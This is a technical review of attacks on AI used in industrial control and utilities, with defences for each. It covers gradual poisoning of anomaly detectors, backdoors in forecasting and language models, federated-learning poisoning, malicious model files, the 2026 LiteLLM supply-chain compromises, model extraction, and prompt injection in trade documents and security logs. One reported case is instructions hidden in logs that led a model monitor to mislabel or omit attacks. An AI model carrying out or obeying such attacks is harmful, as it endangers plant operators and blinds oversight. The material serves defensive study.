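A detector that retrains itself can discard any reading that set off an alarm. This stops an attacker from feeding it readings of 60, but not from changing the readings slowly. Suppose the one-sensor detector retrains every week on the previous week's readings, and an attacker raises the reported values by 0.5 each week. In the first week, about 0.6% of readings exceed the threshold of 53, compared with the usual 0.1%, which few operators would notice. The threshold then rises with the data, and after 20 weeks the reported average is 60 and the threshold is about 63, although no week looked very different from the one before.

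Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) were the first to demonstrate poisoning attacks on neural detectors for industrial control systems, in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*. Their attacker knew the detector's full design and could falsify a sensor, but had to send the same false values to the PLC and the detector. Earlier research had found evasion difficult under that constraint, and poisoning offers a way around it.

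In the simpler of their two methods, the attacker starts from normal readings and moves halfway towards the false readings needed for the final attack. If that would cause an alarm, the attacker takes a smaller step. The detector retrains on the accepted readings, and the attacker repeats the process until the final attack no longer causes an alarm.

The researchers tried to hide seven attacks that falsified water levels in the SWaT data. They hid all seven from a detector that examined two time steps at once, using between 1 and 11 stretches of poisoned data, and six from a detector that examined 30, using between 5 and 39. The one failure occurred with a stricter alarm threshold. Each detector monitored only three or four signals, so the results may not apply to one that monitors a whole plant.

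Recorded data does not change in response to an attacker's actions, so the researchers also used the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant. They ran four attacks, each of which forced a shutdown. Without poisoning, the detector raised between 73 and 349 alerts per attack. After 4 to 11 stretches of poisoned data, it raised none in three of the attacks. In the fourth, it raised 71 just before the shutdown, too late to be useful.

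But the simulated controllers also reacted to the false readings, which changed the process. Too large a step could shut the plant down before the attacker was ready. The researchers had to train one model to predict how the other signals would respond and another to predict shutdowns. An attacker at a real plant would need data for both models and would have little opportunity to practise.

Poisoning also worked better when the attacker knew the detector's design. In tests across 70 configurations, poisoned data created for one type of neural network weakened another type's response to the attack but never hid the attack completely. Keeping a detector's design secret therefore gives an operator some protection, although a patient intruder may be able to discover it.

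### Backdoors in solar and wind forecasts

Contamination usually weakens a detector in ordinary use, which a careful engineer may notice. A backdoor does not weaken a model unless its trigger is present. To plant a backdoor in a forecasting model, an attacker adds a small pattern to some of the past readings in the training data and replaces the values that follow with a false outcome. The model learns to predict that outcome whenever the pattern appears. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker must later get the same pattern into the live readings.

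Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Intention*, tested backdoors in forecasts of local renewable generation. Grid software uses such forecasts to schedule batteries, voltage equipment and power purchases. The researchers chose the false forecasts that would do the most harm to those schedules, rather than those with the largest error. They ran simulations on four standard test networks with 13 to 123 nodes. The table gives the averages. The excess is how far losses and penalties (for voltage control) or operating costs (for the other tasks) were above the best achievable result.

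| Task | Excess, clean model | Excess, backdoor triggered | Violations, clean model | Violations, backdoor triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage control | 11% | 87% | 0.12% | 0.80% |
| Scheduling generation and storage | 1.3% | 18.5% | 0.07% | 0.28% |
| Both, with electric vehicle charging | 3.1% | 27.8% | 0.14% | 0.48% |

In one example, the model predicted too much solar power, so the batteries did not charge enough in advance. The network then had to buy power at peak prices and interrupt vehicle charging in the evening. When the researchers assumed that the utility could not limit charging, the scheduling software found no workable solution. Otherwise the harm was mostly financial, since the violations stayed below 1% on average.

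Ordinary testing would probably have missed the backdoor. On the 33-node network, the backdoored model's average forecast error without the trigger was 0.172, compared with 0.163 for a clean model. Two anomaly detectors did little better than chance at finding the poisoned data.

Chen and colleagues train the forecaster and the trigger together, adjusting each to suit the other, although they describe their attacker as having no access to the forecaster's design or training. An intruder in a utility's data historian would have less control than this method requires. The attacker's position is closer to that of a dishonest supplier who delivers an altered model. The results show that a forecaster can contain a damaging backdoor, but they are weaker evidence that altered records alone would create one.

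### How many documents can backdoor a language model

Language models learn from large collections of text, much of it from the public web. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of that text to poison a model, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. A team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in October 2025.

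Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, in which a trigger phrase preceded meaningless text. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, while 100 documents did not work. The largest model had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Its 250 poisoned documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or fragments of words, out of 260 billion:

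420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task. They taught Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

A few bad readings in the right place are also enough to corrupt a nearest-neighbour detector, though for a different reason. Here too, defenders cannot rely on adding clean data to offset the poisoned data.

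The study does not show that 250 documents could sabotage a commercial assistant. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive the safety training that developers normally apply after initial training. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch languages. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and teaching a model to give subtly wrong maintenance advice or misuse a software tool might take many more documents. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, so the study also does not show whether the number of documents needed stays constant for much larger models.

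Most utilities buy their language models and cannot inspect the original training data, but they have more control over fine-tuning. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own maintenance reports and its contractors' manuals should assume that a small number of bad documents could affect the model, even in a large archive.

### Models that several utilities train together

A single plant has few recorded attacks to train a model on, and utilities are reluctant to share their operating data. Federated learning lets them train a common model without pooling that data. Each plant trains a copy on its own readings and sends a central server only the changes to the model's parameters. The server combines these changes and returns a new version of the model. Because the server never receives the readings, it cannot check whether they were genuine.

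Some servers limit any one plant's influence when they combine updates. If five plants propose changes of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 20 to a parameter, the average is 5.6 but the median is 2. Using the median works well against an attacker who sends an absurd update. But an attacker who follows the normal training procedure on false readings may produce a change of 3, which doesn't stand out from the other plants' changes.

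Nijsse and colleagues tested this in September 2026 with ten simulated plants, three of them malicious. Half of the data the malicious plants trained on came from attacks but was labelled normal, so that the shared detector would stop recognising those attacks. The table shows the results for six ways of combining updates, across four kinds of false data. Recall is measured only on the attacks that the malicious plants wanted to hide.

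| How the server combines updates | Poisoned updates accepted | Recall lost, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 100% | 6.0 to 8.6 |
| Median | 100% | 4.2 to 6.2 |
| Average after limiting the size of each update | 100% | 2.7 to 6.5 |
| Average without the extreme values | 34% | 1.4 to 5.3 |
| Comparison with the server's own clean data (FLTrust) | 8 to 11% | 1.4 to 2.0 |
| Only the update closest to the others (Krum) | 0% | 9.2 |

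Krum rejected every poisoned update but still had the largest loss, because it used one plant's update and ignored the rest. A seventh method, which looks for plants that repeatedly send similar updates, accepted all the updates from one kind of false data. FLTrust did best, but it requires the server to have its own trustworthy data.

The overall F1 score did not fall under plain averaging. Attacks made up less than 12% of the test data, and the poisoning affected only a few of them. An operator who checked only the overall score would have concluded that the model was sound.

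The researchers then added a check on the training data. The server rejects an update if more than 1% of the plant's readings violate physical invariants, such as the link between a pump's state and the flow through it. With nine invariants, the check accepted all ten honest plants and rejected all the fabricated data. Replayed recordings of real attacks were harder to detect, because some attacks violate none of the invariants. An attacker who knew the invariants could also adjust the false readings to satisfy them, and 63% of the adjusted batches passed, but the adjustment weakened the poison. Together, the adjustment and the check removed 78% of the damage, with a 95% confidence interval of 57 to 97%.

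Those results may be optimistic. The researchers began with five invariants and loosened the selection rules after that set missed a ten-hour attack, so they partly fitted the larger set to the attacks in the test. With the original five, the check added no significant protection beyond the burden of the adjustment. The ten "plants" were also periods from one real plant's record. Separate utilities would differ more, which would probably make false updates harder to distinguish from honest ones. However, the attacker's adjustments were sometimes clumsy. One batch contained a flow of −62 cubic metres an hour, which a basic range check could have caught.

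A utility can use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method, to show that its data passed the check without revealing the readings. In the researchers' version, the proof took 12 seconds to create and covered a random sample of 32 out of 1,024 readings. The proof does not show that the plant trained on the data it submitted, so a malicious plant could submit good data and train on something else.

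### Protecting the data and controlling retraining

A digital signature can protect a reading on its way from the plant to the training server. The PLC or a nearby gateway signs each record, and the training software rejects any record that no longer matches its signature. This should expose data altered in the historian or damaged during export. If the signed record also includes the time and a sequence number, the software can detect missing readings and genuine readings in the wrong order. Physical checks are weak against such rearrangement. When Nijsse and colleagues spliced together segments of genuine data, fewer than 0.4% of the rows violated an invariant.

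Signatures do not show whether the plant was operating normally when the data was recorded. Data from the three hours of undetected pump manipulation in March would have valid signatures. Operators therefore also need provenance, a record of where each part of the training set came from, who labelled it as normal and what software has changed it since. Once investigators discover a hidden attack, provenance lets them find and remove the affected data, though it will not identify the attack by itself. For a weather feed, the utility can keep a copy of the data it received and compare it with a second provider's.

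A protected calibration set is probably the most useful defence for an anomaly detector. It contains recordings of normal operation and of known or simulated attacks, stored where neither the historian's users nor the retraining software can change them. Engineers test every new version of the model against it before use. In the one-sensor example, testing with a single stored reading of 60 would show that the contaminated detector no longer raises an alarm. Engineers should compare results for each attack separately, because an overall score can hide a few attacks that the new version no longer detects. The set needs new recordings as the plant changes, and it will not reveal a backdoor unless it contains the trigger.

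Some calculations are also less sensitive to bad data. For bell-shaped data with 10% contamination, the one-sensor detector's threshold would be about 53.6 instead of 60.4 if it used the median and estimated the spread from the median distance from that median. In Ozbek and colleagues' results, PCA was similarly less sensitive than an LSTM autoencoder, but with clean training data PCA missed 31% of attacks, while the autoencoder missed 20%. A plant with well-controlled records may reasonably prefer the more accurate autoencoder, but one that retrains on poorly documented exports probably should not.

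Kravchik and colleagues found that running two detectors in parallel made gradual poisoning harder. On artificial data, an attacker needed 3 to 5 stretches of poisoned data to deceive a detector of either short or long sequences alone, but 12 to deceive both. A larger attack needed 5 to 8 stretches against one detector and 62 against both. Lowering the alarm threshold also helped. On the SWaT data, the researchers could reduce it from 0.2 to 0.05 without causing false alarms, though a noisier plant might not allow as large a reduction.

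Retraining should require approval. An engineer can compare each new model with the original approved version as well as with last week's, because gradual poisoning keeps each weekly change small. In the 20-week example, a rule requiring review once the average had moved more than 2 units from its original value would have stopped the process in week 5. Ageing equipment can cause the same movement, so the engineer would still have to investigate the cause.

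Holding new data back before training gives operators time to discover an intrusion. With a 90-day delay, an operator who found an intruder after 42 days could discard the affected readings before training a model on them. The model would adapt more slowly to real changes, which may be acceptable for a pump but not for a process that changes every few weeks. Operators should also keep earlier versions of each model and a list of the data used to train each version. Otherwise, when they discover that one month's readings were false, they will not know which models to replace or have a clean version to restore.

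## Tampered and stolen models

Even if the training data is clean, an attacker can alter the finished model file, or the software around it, before it reaches the plant. Models are also worth stealing, because an attacker can practise on a copy, which also contains information about the plant it came from.

### What an operator installs with an AI product

A predictive maintenance system usually includes most of the parts below. An operator that runs an AI agent will probably have all of them.

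| Part | What it does | What an attacker could do by altering it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers the model learned in training | Make the model miss a chosen fault |
| Loading code | Reads the model file and rebuilds the model in memory | Run commands on the computer that loads the file |
| Software packages | Supply mathematics, data handling and connections to other models | Steal passwords or install remote access |
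| Serving software | Takes in requests and returns the model's answers | Read or change both |
| Tool connectors | Let an agent look things up in other systems or command them | Return false data or send unwanted commands |
| Vendor updates | Replace any of the above | Do any of these things at many sites |

The weights are the only part of an AI system that ordinary software lacks, and they are the hardest part to inspect. An engineer can compare the old and new versions of a vendor's program line by line, but retraining a model changes most of its weights at once, and nobody can tell by reading them whether the new model has learned to overlook a particular bearing fault.

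Like a compromised vendor cloud, a tampered update could reach many customers at once, through connections that their firewalls already allow.

### Model files that run code when loaded

*DITTO* (2026), which presents a scanner for model files, distinguishes two kinds of file format. Data-based formats, such as Safetensors and GGUF, allow only data in a fixed layout. Files in code-based formats contain instructions for rebuilding the model, which makes these formats more flexible but less safe.

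Pickle, Python's own format for saving objects, is a widely used code-based format. When a model is loaded, a small interpreter follows the instructions in the file's Pickle data one by one until the model is complete. Those instructions can call ordinary Python functions, including functions that start other programs. A malicious file can therefore run a command when an engineer loads a downloaded model, even just to try it out. The command runs with that engineer's permissions, and the model can still work normally.

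*PickleBall* (2025) found that the Pickle file format was common among the most popular models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Existing defences were insecure or did not work with a substantial fraction of these models. The paper's own loader accepted most of the harmless models tested and blocked all known attacks in the malicious ones, though it might not block a new attack. Scanning files in advance is hard because the scanner has to find exactly the instructions that the loading software would carry out.

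### Compromised AI packages in 2026

The best-documented compromises involve LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that passes requests from a company's applications to AI models. A gateway holds the keys to the company's model accounts and often has access to the company's data. In 2026, attackers twice published malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public index from which programmers install Python packages.

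The first attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's build system used. According to SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), an intruder stole a Trivy access token in late February. Trivy's maker replaced its credentials, but not all at once, which left some access open. A criminal group called TeamPCP used that access to publish a malicious version of Trivy on 19 March. Two malicious LiteLLM releases followed on 24 March. The first release ran its malware when a program used LiteLLM. The second, published 13 minutes later, ran it whenever Python started on the computer. The malware collected cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials.

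A mistake made the malware start so many processes that machines crashed, and engineers discovered it by tracing the crashes to the package. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts the first report at 1 hour 19 minutes after upload and the quarantine, which blocked further downloads, at 2 hours 32 minutes. But LiteLLM says the packages were live for only about 40 minutes.

The download counts also differ. PyPI counted more than 119,000, while *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) cites an analysis that found 46,996 in 46 minutes. These figures work out to roughly 780 and 1,020 downloads a minute, so the counts differ mostly because they assume the packages were available for different lengths of time. Automated build systems may download the same package many times, so neither figure measures how many computers were infected. The same analysis found 2,337 other packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88%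 of which allowed the malicious versions.

After the March attack, LiteLLM built a new release pipeline with isolated environments and stronger security checks, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). In October attackers used the project's own pipeline to publish malware. Two LiteLLM employees, Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, give the sequence:

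- On 27 May, somebody at LiteLLM accidentally published a master key for an experimental agent platform. Staff noticed and removed the file, but never revoked the key.
- On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the platform and found a token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub account, where the project keeps its code. The attacker then stole tokens from two engineers.
- On 21 October, the attacker pointed the release system at a malicious copy of the code. One stolen token started the release and another approved it.

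LiteLLM normally required approval for a release from an account tied to a physical device in the office. It had relaxed that rule the same week to publish fixes faster, although the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway.

LiteLLM's maintainers discovered the malicious release after about 80 minutes, but by then the attacker had had access for 11 days. PyPI offered the package for 1 hour 43 minutes, and prebuilt Docker images containing it stayed up for 2 hours 40 minutes. Microsoft's analysis, *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026), also describes malware that ran at Python startup, stole credentials and loaded further code. The private version for LiteLLM's enterprise customers was unaffected. *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)* (Neely, 2026) pointed out that ten days later nobody knew how many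 systems had installed the malicious public version.

In November, attackers hijacked Microsoft's official Agent Framework package, which developers use to build AI agents (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*). Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* describes another credential stealer that ran every time Python started. This one looked for secrets from Microsoft's Azure cloud and GitHub's build system.

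Attackers stole credentials in all three cases, and none of these accounts describes a change to a model's weights. So far, the well-documented danger is that intruders can use AI software to get into a company, a more ordinary problem than a sabotaged model.

Model-serving software can be vulnerable even without a malicious update. *Off Guard* (Shriki, September 2026) describes a scan by the security company Wiz of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways reachable from the internet. Of these, 9.6% accepted a default master key or required no login. A flaw in the gateway's tool connector let anybody open a session with a made-up token, and the researchers confirmed it on hundreds of gateways. A second flaw let a logged-in user run code with full control of the machine. If such a gateway also connected an agent to a plant's data, an intruder could probably use the same connection.

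### Whether the malware reached infrastructure operators

No one has publicly confirmed that any of these compromises reached an infrastructure operator's control systems. The closest evidence is a collection of stolen files from the March campaign. The security company CloudSEK matched them to more than 2,500 organisations, including the energy company Fortum (823 exposed secrets), FedEx (164) and the German railway Deutsche Bahn (25). The files also show activity from Siemens Energy's build systems, but no exposed secrets. CloudSEK says these organisations are only "potentially exposed" unless someone verifies an intrusion.

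The list is also weak evidence about AI software. SOCRadar examined 2,188 of the records and found that 95% of the organisations first appeared before the malicious LiteLLM packages existed. Their exposure probably came from Trivy, which a company may use without having any AI. The files came from software build systems, which normally belong to office IT. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack* (Paganini, 2026) cites an estimate that technology, banking and healthcare were the most affected sectors.

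Some of the exposure led to intrusions. SOCRadar cites an assessment by the EU's cybersecurity service that attackers used the Trivy compromise to enter a European Commission cloud account and took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data. CloudSEK reports an FBI warning from July 2026 that criminals were likely to use the stolen credentials long after the theft. An energy company that removed the package but kept its old passwords would still be at risk.

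### Copying a model through its answers

An attacker doesn't always need the model file, because each answer discloses something about the weights. Take a very simple model of pump failure, with invented numbers:

score = 0.3 × vibration + 0.02 × temperature − 1.5

Someone who can query the model but does not know these numbers can recover them with three queries. The score is −1.5 when both inputs are zero, −1.2 when only the vibration is raised to 1, and −1.48 when only the temperature is raised to 1. The differences from the first score, 0.3 and 0.02, are the weights of the two inputs. Recovering a linear model with n inputs takes n + 1 queries.

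Many neural networks use a function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. This makes the network's response linear in pieces, with a change in slope wherever one of its units switches on or off. An attacker who finds enough of these points can work out the weights. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, note that exact attacks of this kind rely on high-precision arithmetic and work only on relatively small or simple networks. Against a larger model, the attacker can make an approximate copy by collecting many questions and answers and training a new model to imitate them.

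Operators can limit how many queries a user sends and how precise the answers are (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026, *Kraken*). A detector that reports only "alarm" or "no alarm" reveals much less per query than one that reports a score to six decimal places. The drawback is that operators lose the score, which may help them judge how serious an alarm is.

### Copying a model from a device

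Edge devices, such as smart cameras, drones and small computers at remote pumping stations, run the model locally. Query limits do not help once an attacker has the device. If its storage is unencrypted, the attacker can copy the model file.

If the file is encrypted, the attacker can try to recover the model's weights by measuring the processor while it runs the model. The processor's power use and electromagnetic emissions depend slightly on the data, for instance on how many binary digits are 1. In correlation power analysis, the attacker supplies known inputs, tries several guesses for a weight, and calculates how many 1s each guess would produce in each result. The guess whose counts best match the changes in the measured signal is probably right. The table shows an example with a weight of 3 and an invented signal.

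| Input | 1s if the weight is 3 | 1s if it is 4 | 1s if it is 5 | Measured signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3.8 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.1 |

A weight of 6 would give the same counts as 3, because doubling a binary number only adds a zero at the end. The attacker would need other evidence to choose between them.

In March 2026 Horvath and colleagues demonstrated weight extraction from an image network with only two layers, running on an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer made for robots and similar devices. They held a Langer RF-B 0.33 electromagnetic probe close to the exposed chip and recorded the signal with an amplifier and a LeCroy oscilloscope that took 20 billion samples a second. In a separate, exploratory test, they detected leakage from a desktop graphics processor running a language model from 100 centimetres away,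 through glass, though detecting leakage falls far short of copying the model.

Larger networks are much harder to copy. Qaiss and colleagues simulated the attack under ideal conditions, with no measurement noise, and counted the measurements needed to make a copy as accurate as the original. An eight-layer image network took 5,000 measurements and an 11-layer one took 20,000, but 200,000 were not enough for a 21-layer network. Recovering the exact weights of even a simple network could take more than 150,000 measurements, while fewer than ten were enough to break a standard encryption method in the same setting.

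One reason is rounding. In the 16-bit format that many models use, the next number after 8 is about 8.008, so adding 0.003 to 8 still gives 8. Weights with contributions that small all leave the same trace, so the attacker cannot tell them apart. Another reason is that data vary less in the deeper layers, which gives the attacker less to correlate.

With realistic noise, the first layer alone required more than ten million measurements. At 100 a second, that would take about 28 hours, which is feasible for someone who has stolen the device but not for an intruder beside a fence. But a thief may not need to measure every weight. Horvath and colleagues point out that many companies adapt a public model by changing only a small set of weights, so the thief can download the rest.

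Other secrets are easier to obtain from physical measurements. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes how different types of layer produce recognisable patterns in a power trace, which can also reveal the number of layers in simpler models. Earlier studies cited in *Guess My Weight* (2026) obtained information about a network's inputs from power and electromagnetic measurements. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) is about extracting users' prompts and the model's answers. At a plant, those prompts could include an operator's questions about a fault.

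### What a copy discloses about a plant

A thief can calculate an operating limit from a few numbers in the pump model. If the alarm sounds at a score of 1, then at 60 °C it sounds at a vibration of (1 + 1.5 − 1.2) / 0.3 ≈ 4.3. An intruder who kept the vibration at 4 could wear out the bearings without setting off the alarm.

A thief can often learn about a plant from a stolen model without any calculation. Models commonly come with the average and range of every input, because the software uses them to scale the readings. That list gives the plant's normal pressures, flows and temperatures, and the sensor names may identify the equipment. A detector that predicts each reading from the others also contains clues to the plant's layout, since pumps and tanks that strongly affect each other are probably connected. A demand forecast shows when the site is busy or quiet. In freight, a stock forecast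 could show a thief when a warehouse will be full of expensive goods.

Some models contain their training data. A nearest-neighbour detector, for example, has to store its training readings, so anyone who copies it gets them too. A stolen dataset generally reveals more than a stolen model, including the dates of past faults and how quickly operators reacted.

A copy also turns a black-box attacker into a white-box one, or nearly so. Each failed attempt to disguise an attack may raise an alarm on the real system, but with a copy the attacker can test thousands of false readings in private, use the weights to calculate which changes lower the alarm score fastest, and send the plant only readings that passed. Full knowledge made attackers far more successful in the liquid-mixing experiment. The attacker still needs a separate way to change the live readings.

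An attacker may need only an approximate copy of the detector. Qaiss and colleagues found that an approximate copy takes orders of magnitude fewer measurements than an exact one, and they note that it can be used to prepare deceptive inputs. The attacker can allow for the copy's errors by aiming well below the alarm threshold. If the operator finds out, retraining the detector makes the copy less accurate, but the pumps and pipes being modeled stay the same.

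### What each defence cannot detect

A digital signature shows that a file has not changed since somebody signed it with a particular key. It would not have exposed the October version of LiteLLM because, as LiteLLM wrote, the project's own pipeline "built, signed and published" it. In November the project stopped signing with a stored key, which an attacker could steal, but this change would not have stopped the October attacker, who controlled the pipeline. PyPI also recommends attestations, which let users see when a release did not come through the project's usual process. They might have helped in March if the attackers uploaded the packages directly, but SOCRadar notes that accounts of this step differ. A valid signature also does not show that the training data was clean, since a vendor could unknowingly train a backdoored forecaster and sign it.

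Operators should insist on safe file formats where they can, because these formats stop a model file from running code. Using a safe format doesn't help detect altered weights, because a sabotaged model is a list of numbers just as an intact one is. A product may also come with its own loading script, which can run code whatever the format of the model file.

A component inventory, often called a software bill of materials, lists every package and version in a product. An operator with a good inventory could have found every copy of LiteLLM 1.107.0 within minutes. The inventory has to include indirect components, because in March LiteLLM could be installed as part of other AI tools such as MLflow and CrewAI. But the malicious release would have looked like any other entry, since an inventory lists names and versions. The inventory would probably also have left out Trivy, which ran on the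 supplier's build system and was not part of the product.

Updating in stages gives other people time to discover a problem. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the latest version automatically. It recommends lock files, which accept only packages with a known checksum, and suggests waiting, for example three days, before installing anything new. That delay would have avoided both malicious LiteLLM releases, since each was available for less than three hours. A delay works only if someone else installs the package first and notices the malware. The March malware might have gone unnoticed for much longer if it hadn't contained a bug.

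Waiting to install updates also leaves known flaws open. LiteLLM (2026) warns that attackers with AI agents can immediately use a published fix to work out the flaw it repairs, so operators need a faster route for urgent fixes. Trying a new model at one site first limits the damage from an obvious fault, but the trial won't reveal a backdoor if its trigger never appears.

Hardware-protected storage keeps the encryption key in a security chip, which releases it only to approved software. A thief who removes the storage card gets an unreadable file. The processor still has to work with the decrypted weights, so an attacker can measure its emissions, and the model still answers queries. The chip also cannot verify that the model was sound when the vendor delivered it. This protection is most useful at unattended sites, where a thief could take the device and work on it for weeks.

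## Instructions hidden in documents and logs that language models read

An attacker can misuse a language model without altering it or having a login, by putting text where the model will read it. This is prompt injection, the attack that made a robot's software follow instructions on a printed sign. It also works through invoices, maintenance notes and log entries that outsiders wrote.

### Why a model cannot reliably separate data from instructions

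The software around a language model joins the operator's standing instructions, the user's request and the text of any document into a single sequence of tokens, and the model calculates each part of its answer from the whole sequence. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) explains that a user's message can override the operator's rules because both are in the same context window, the text that a model processes at one time. A document in that window can also override the operator's rules.

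Attackers once exploited a similar weakness in databases by typing commands into web forms. Programmers largely solved it by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. Nobody has found an equivalent for language models. Developers mark where each part of the input begins and train the model to give priority to the operator's instructions, but training only makes the model less likely to follow instructions in a document. The model can't ignore all such instructions either, because a user may want a work order that follows the manufacturer's manual.

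Suppose a contractor sends a utility an inspection report on a pump, and somebody has added an instruction for the model to record worn bearings as sound. Software extracts the report's text, including any text too small or faint for a person to notice, and the model writes a summary that lists the bearings as sound. If the summary goes only into the maintenance records, it creates a false entry that might later become training data. If the model also advises the maintenance planner, the planner may postpone a repair.

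An AI agent could go further and act on a hidden instruction. Its model requests an action by writing a short structured command, such as the name of a SCADA tool and a new value. Ordinary software carries out the command and adds the result to the model's context window, where it can lead to another command. The command is correctly formed, and nothing in it shows that it came from a sentence in a contractor's report.

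### Injected instructions in six industrial tasks

In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (November 2026) tested prompt injection in industrial and trade documents. They gave five language models documents from six kinds of work and added instructions that conflicted with the task.

| Task | What the model had to produce | Injections that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Product data | A standard digital record from a datasheet | 70.4% |
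| Quality control | An inspection report from an inspector's notes | 70.4% |
| Chemical safety | A hazard summary from a supplier's safety sheet | 64.0% |
| Predictive maintenance | Work orders from sensor logs and technicians' notes | 64.0% |
| Procurement | A structured record of a supplier's offer | 62.8% |
| Customs | Tariff codes and restricted-substance flags from a shipping manifest | 59.0% |

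Some of the injected instructions told the model to disregard part of its task or to break the required format. Others told it to leave out information, replace a true fact with a false one, or disclose something it should have withheld. Of 3,000 trials, 1,953 succeeded, or 65.1%. (The paper describes three versions of each instruction, which would give 4,500 trials. Two versions would give 3,000.)

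The overall figure depends heavily on the choice of models. Injections succeeded in 89.7% of trials with Qwen2.5-7B, 85.5% with Llama 3.1 8B and 83.8% with Mistral-7B, all small models that anyone can download. The rate was 55.8% for GPT-4o and 10.7% for Claude Sonnet. Without the three small models, the average would have been about 33%. The Claude model is called Claude 4.6 Sonnet in the paper's list of models but Claude Sonnet 5 in its results. This matters because Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 resists injection better than Sonnet 4.6.

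False facts were the most successful kind of injection in every task, with success rates from 74% in procurement to 97% in predictive maintenance. GPT-4o accepted them in every trial. Claude accepted them in 45% of trials, but no other kind of injection succeeded against it more than 5% of the time. Watson and colleagues suggest that an instruction to change a fact looks like an ordinary correction. Real documents contain corrections, such as a revised price or a replacement part number, so an operator cannot simply tell the model to ignore all corrections.

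Instructions to leave something out succeeded in 27% of maintenance trials but 78% of quality-control trials. Telling a model to disregard its task was the least successful approach, working in 36 to 58% of trials depending on the task.

Injections hidden in the source document succeeded in 57.0% of trials, compared with 73.2% for those added to the end of the prompt, perhaps because text close to the answer has more influence. A dishonest supplier can normally write only in the document, so the lower figure better reflects that threat. To add text to the prompt, an attacker would need to control the software that assembles or forwards it, such as a compromised LiteLLM gateway.

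The researchers counted successful attacks by searching each output for marker text. This method could count a warning as a successful attack if the model quoted the marker while rejecting the instruction. In one procurement trial, for example, Claude reported an attempt to change a price of $11,040 to one cent and used the correct price. In another, it flagged a suspicious section but did leak a confidential reference number by repeating it in the warning.

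The documents were also synthetic, and the researchers did not measure the models' accuracy without an attack, so the percentages do not estimate how often a real customs entry would be wrong. They are better evidence that a fixed output format does not protect a document system, since the model can still put a false value in the correct field.

### Instructions in log entries

Attackers can plant text in a log more easily than in a supplier document, because a forged document has to look plausible, while a log records whatever they send. For example, logs record the user name from a failed login and the address requested from a web server. Companies increasingly use language models to check these logs for signs of intrusion, so the same message can carry both an attack and an instruction telling the model to ignore it.

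In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested instructions hidden in logs in May 2026, with GPT-4o mini as the analyst. Each test used 200 synthetic log entries, 120 of which recorded attacks. The model had to label the entries, summarise them or recommend a response. Pandey and Bhujang tried four styles of injection: a direct command to ignore earlier instructions, a false claim of authority, an imitation of the log system's formatting, and text that looked encoded.

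Direct commands never caused the model to label an attack harmless, and encoded-looking text failed in every task. But when the model had no special defences, false claims of authority made it label 68% of attacks harmless, and imitated formatting corrupted 96% of summaries. Most of the corrupted summaries left the attack out, played it down or concluded that no action was necessary. Few labelled it harmless, so a monitor that searched only for false labels would have missed nearly all the corrupted summaries.

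The table shows the success rate of the most effective style for each task, followed by the average across all styles and tasks.

| Defence | Labelling, best style | Summarising, best style | Recommending, best style | Average, all styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 39% | 26.6% |
| Tags marking log fields as untrusted | 17% | 75% | 37% | 17.3% |
| Tags, with suspicious phrases removed | 22% | 35% | 21% | 13.2% |
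| Tags, with a fixed set of answers | 33% | 38% | 20% | 11.8% |

Pandey and Bhujang call limiting the model to a fixed set of answers the strongest defence because it has the lowest average attack success rate. That average includes attack styles that hardly ever worked, which an attacker would avoid. Against the most effective style, removing suspicious phrases did about as well or better, though the main results have a margin of error of 7 to 9 percentage points. Fixed answers prevent the model from repeating the attacker's text, but the model still reads that text before choosing an answer.

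The experiment used one older, inexpensive model that could not take any actions. The researchers also built a simulated analyst from earlier findings about prompt injection, which predicted that direct commands would succeed 92% of the time in labelling. The actual rate with the real model was zero. Tests based on last year's attacks can therefore be badly wrong about a current model, and this experiment's results will become outdated too.

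*LogJack* (2026) examines agents that read cloud logs to find faults and can also run commands. An ordinary user may be able to write to such a log by causing an error, because error messages often include the input that triggered them. Outsiders would find it harder to write to a plant's alarm log, but remote-access gateways, email servers and supplier portals all record text from outside. If an assistant reads those logs and also has access to SCADA, an outsider's text could affect what it does there.

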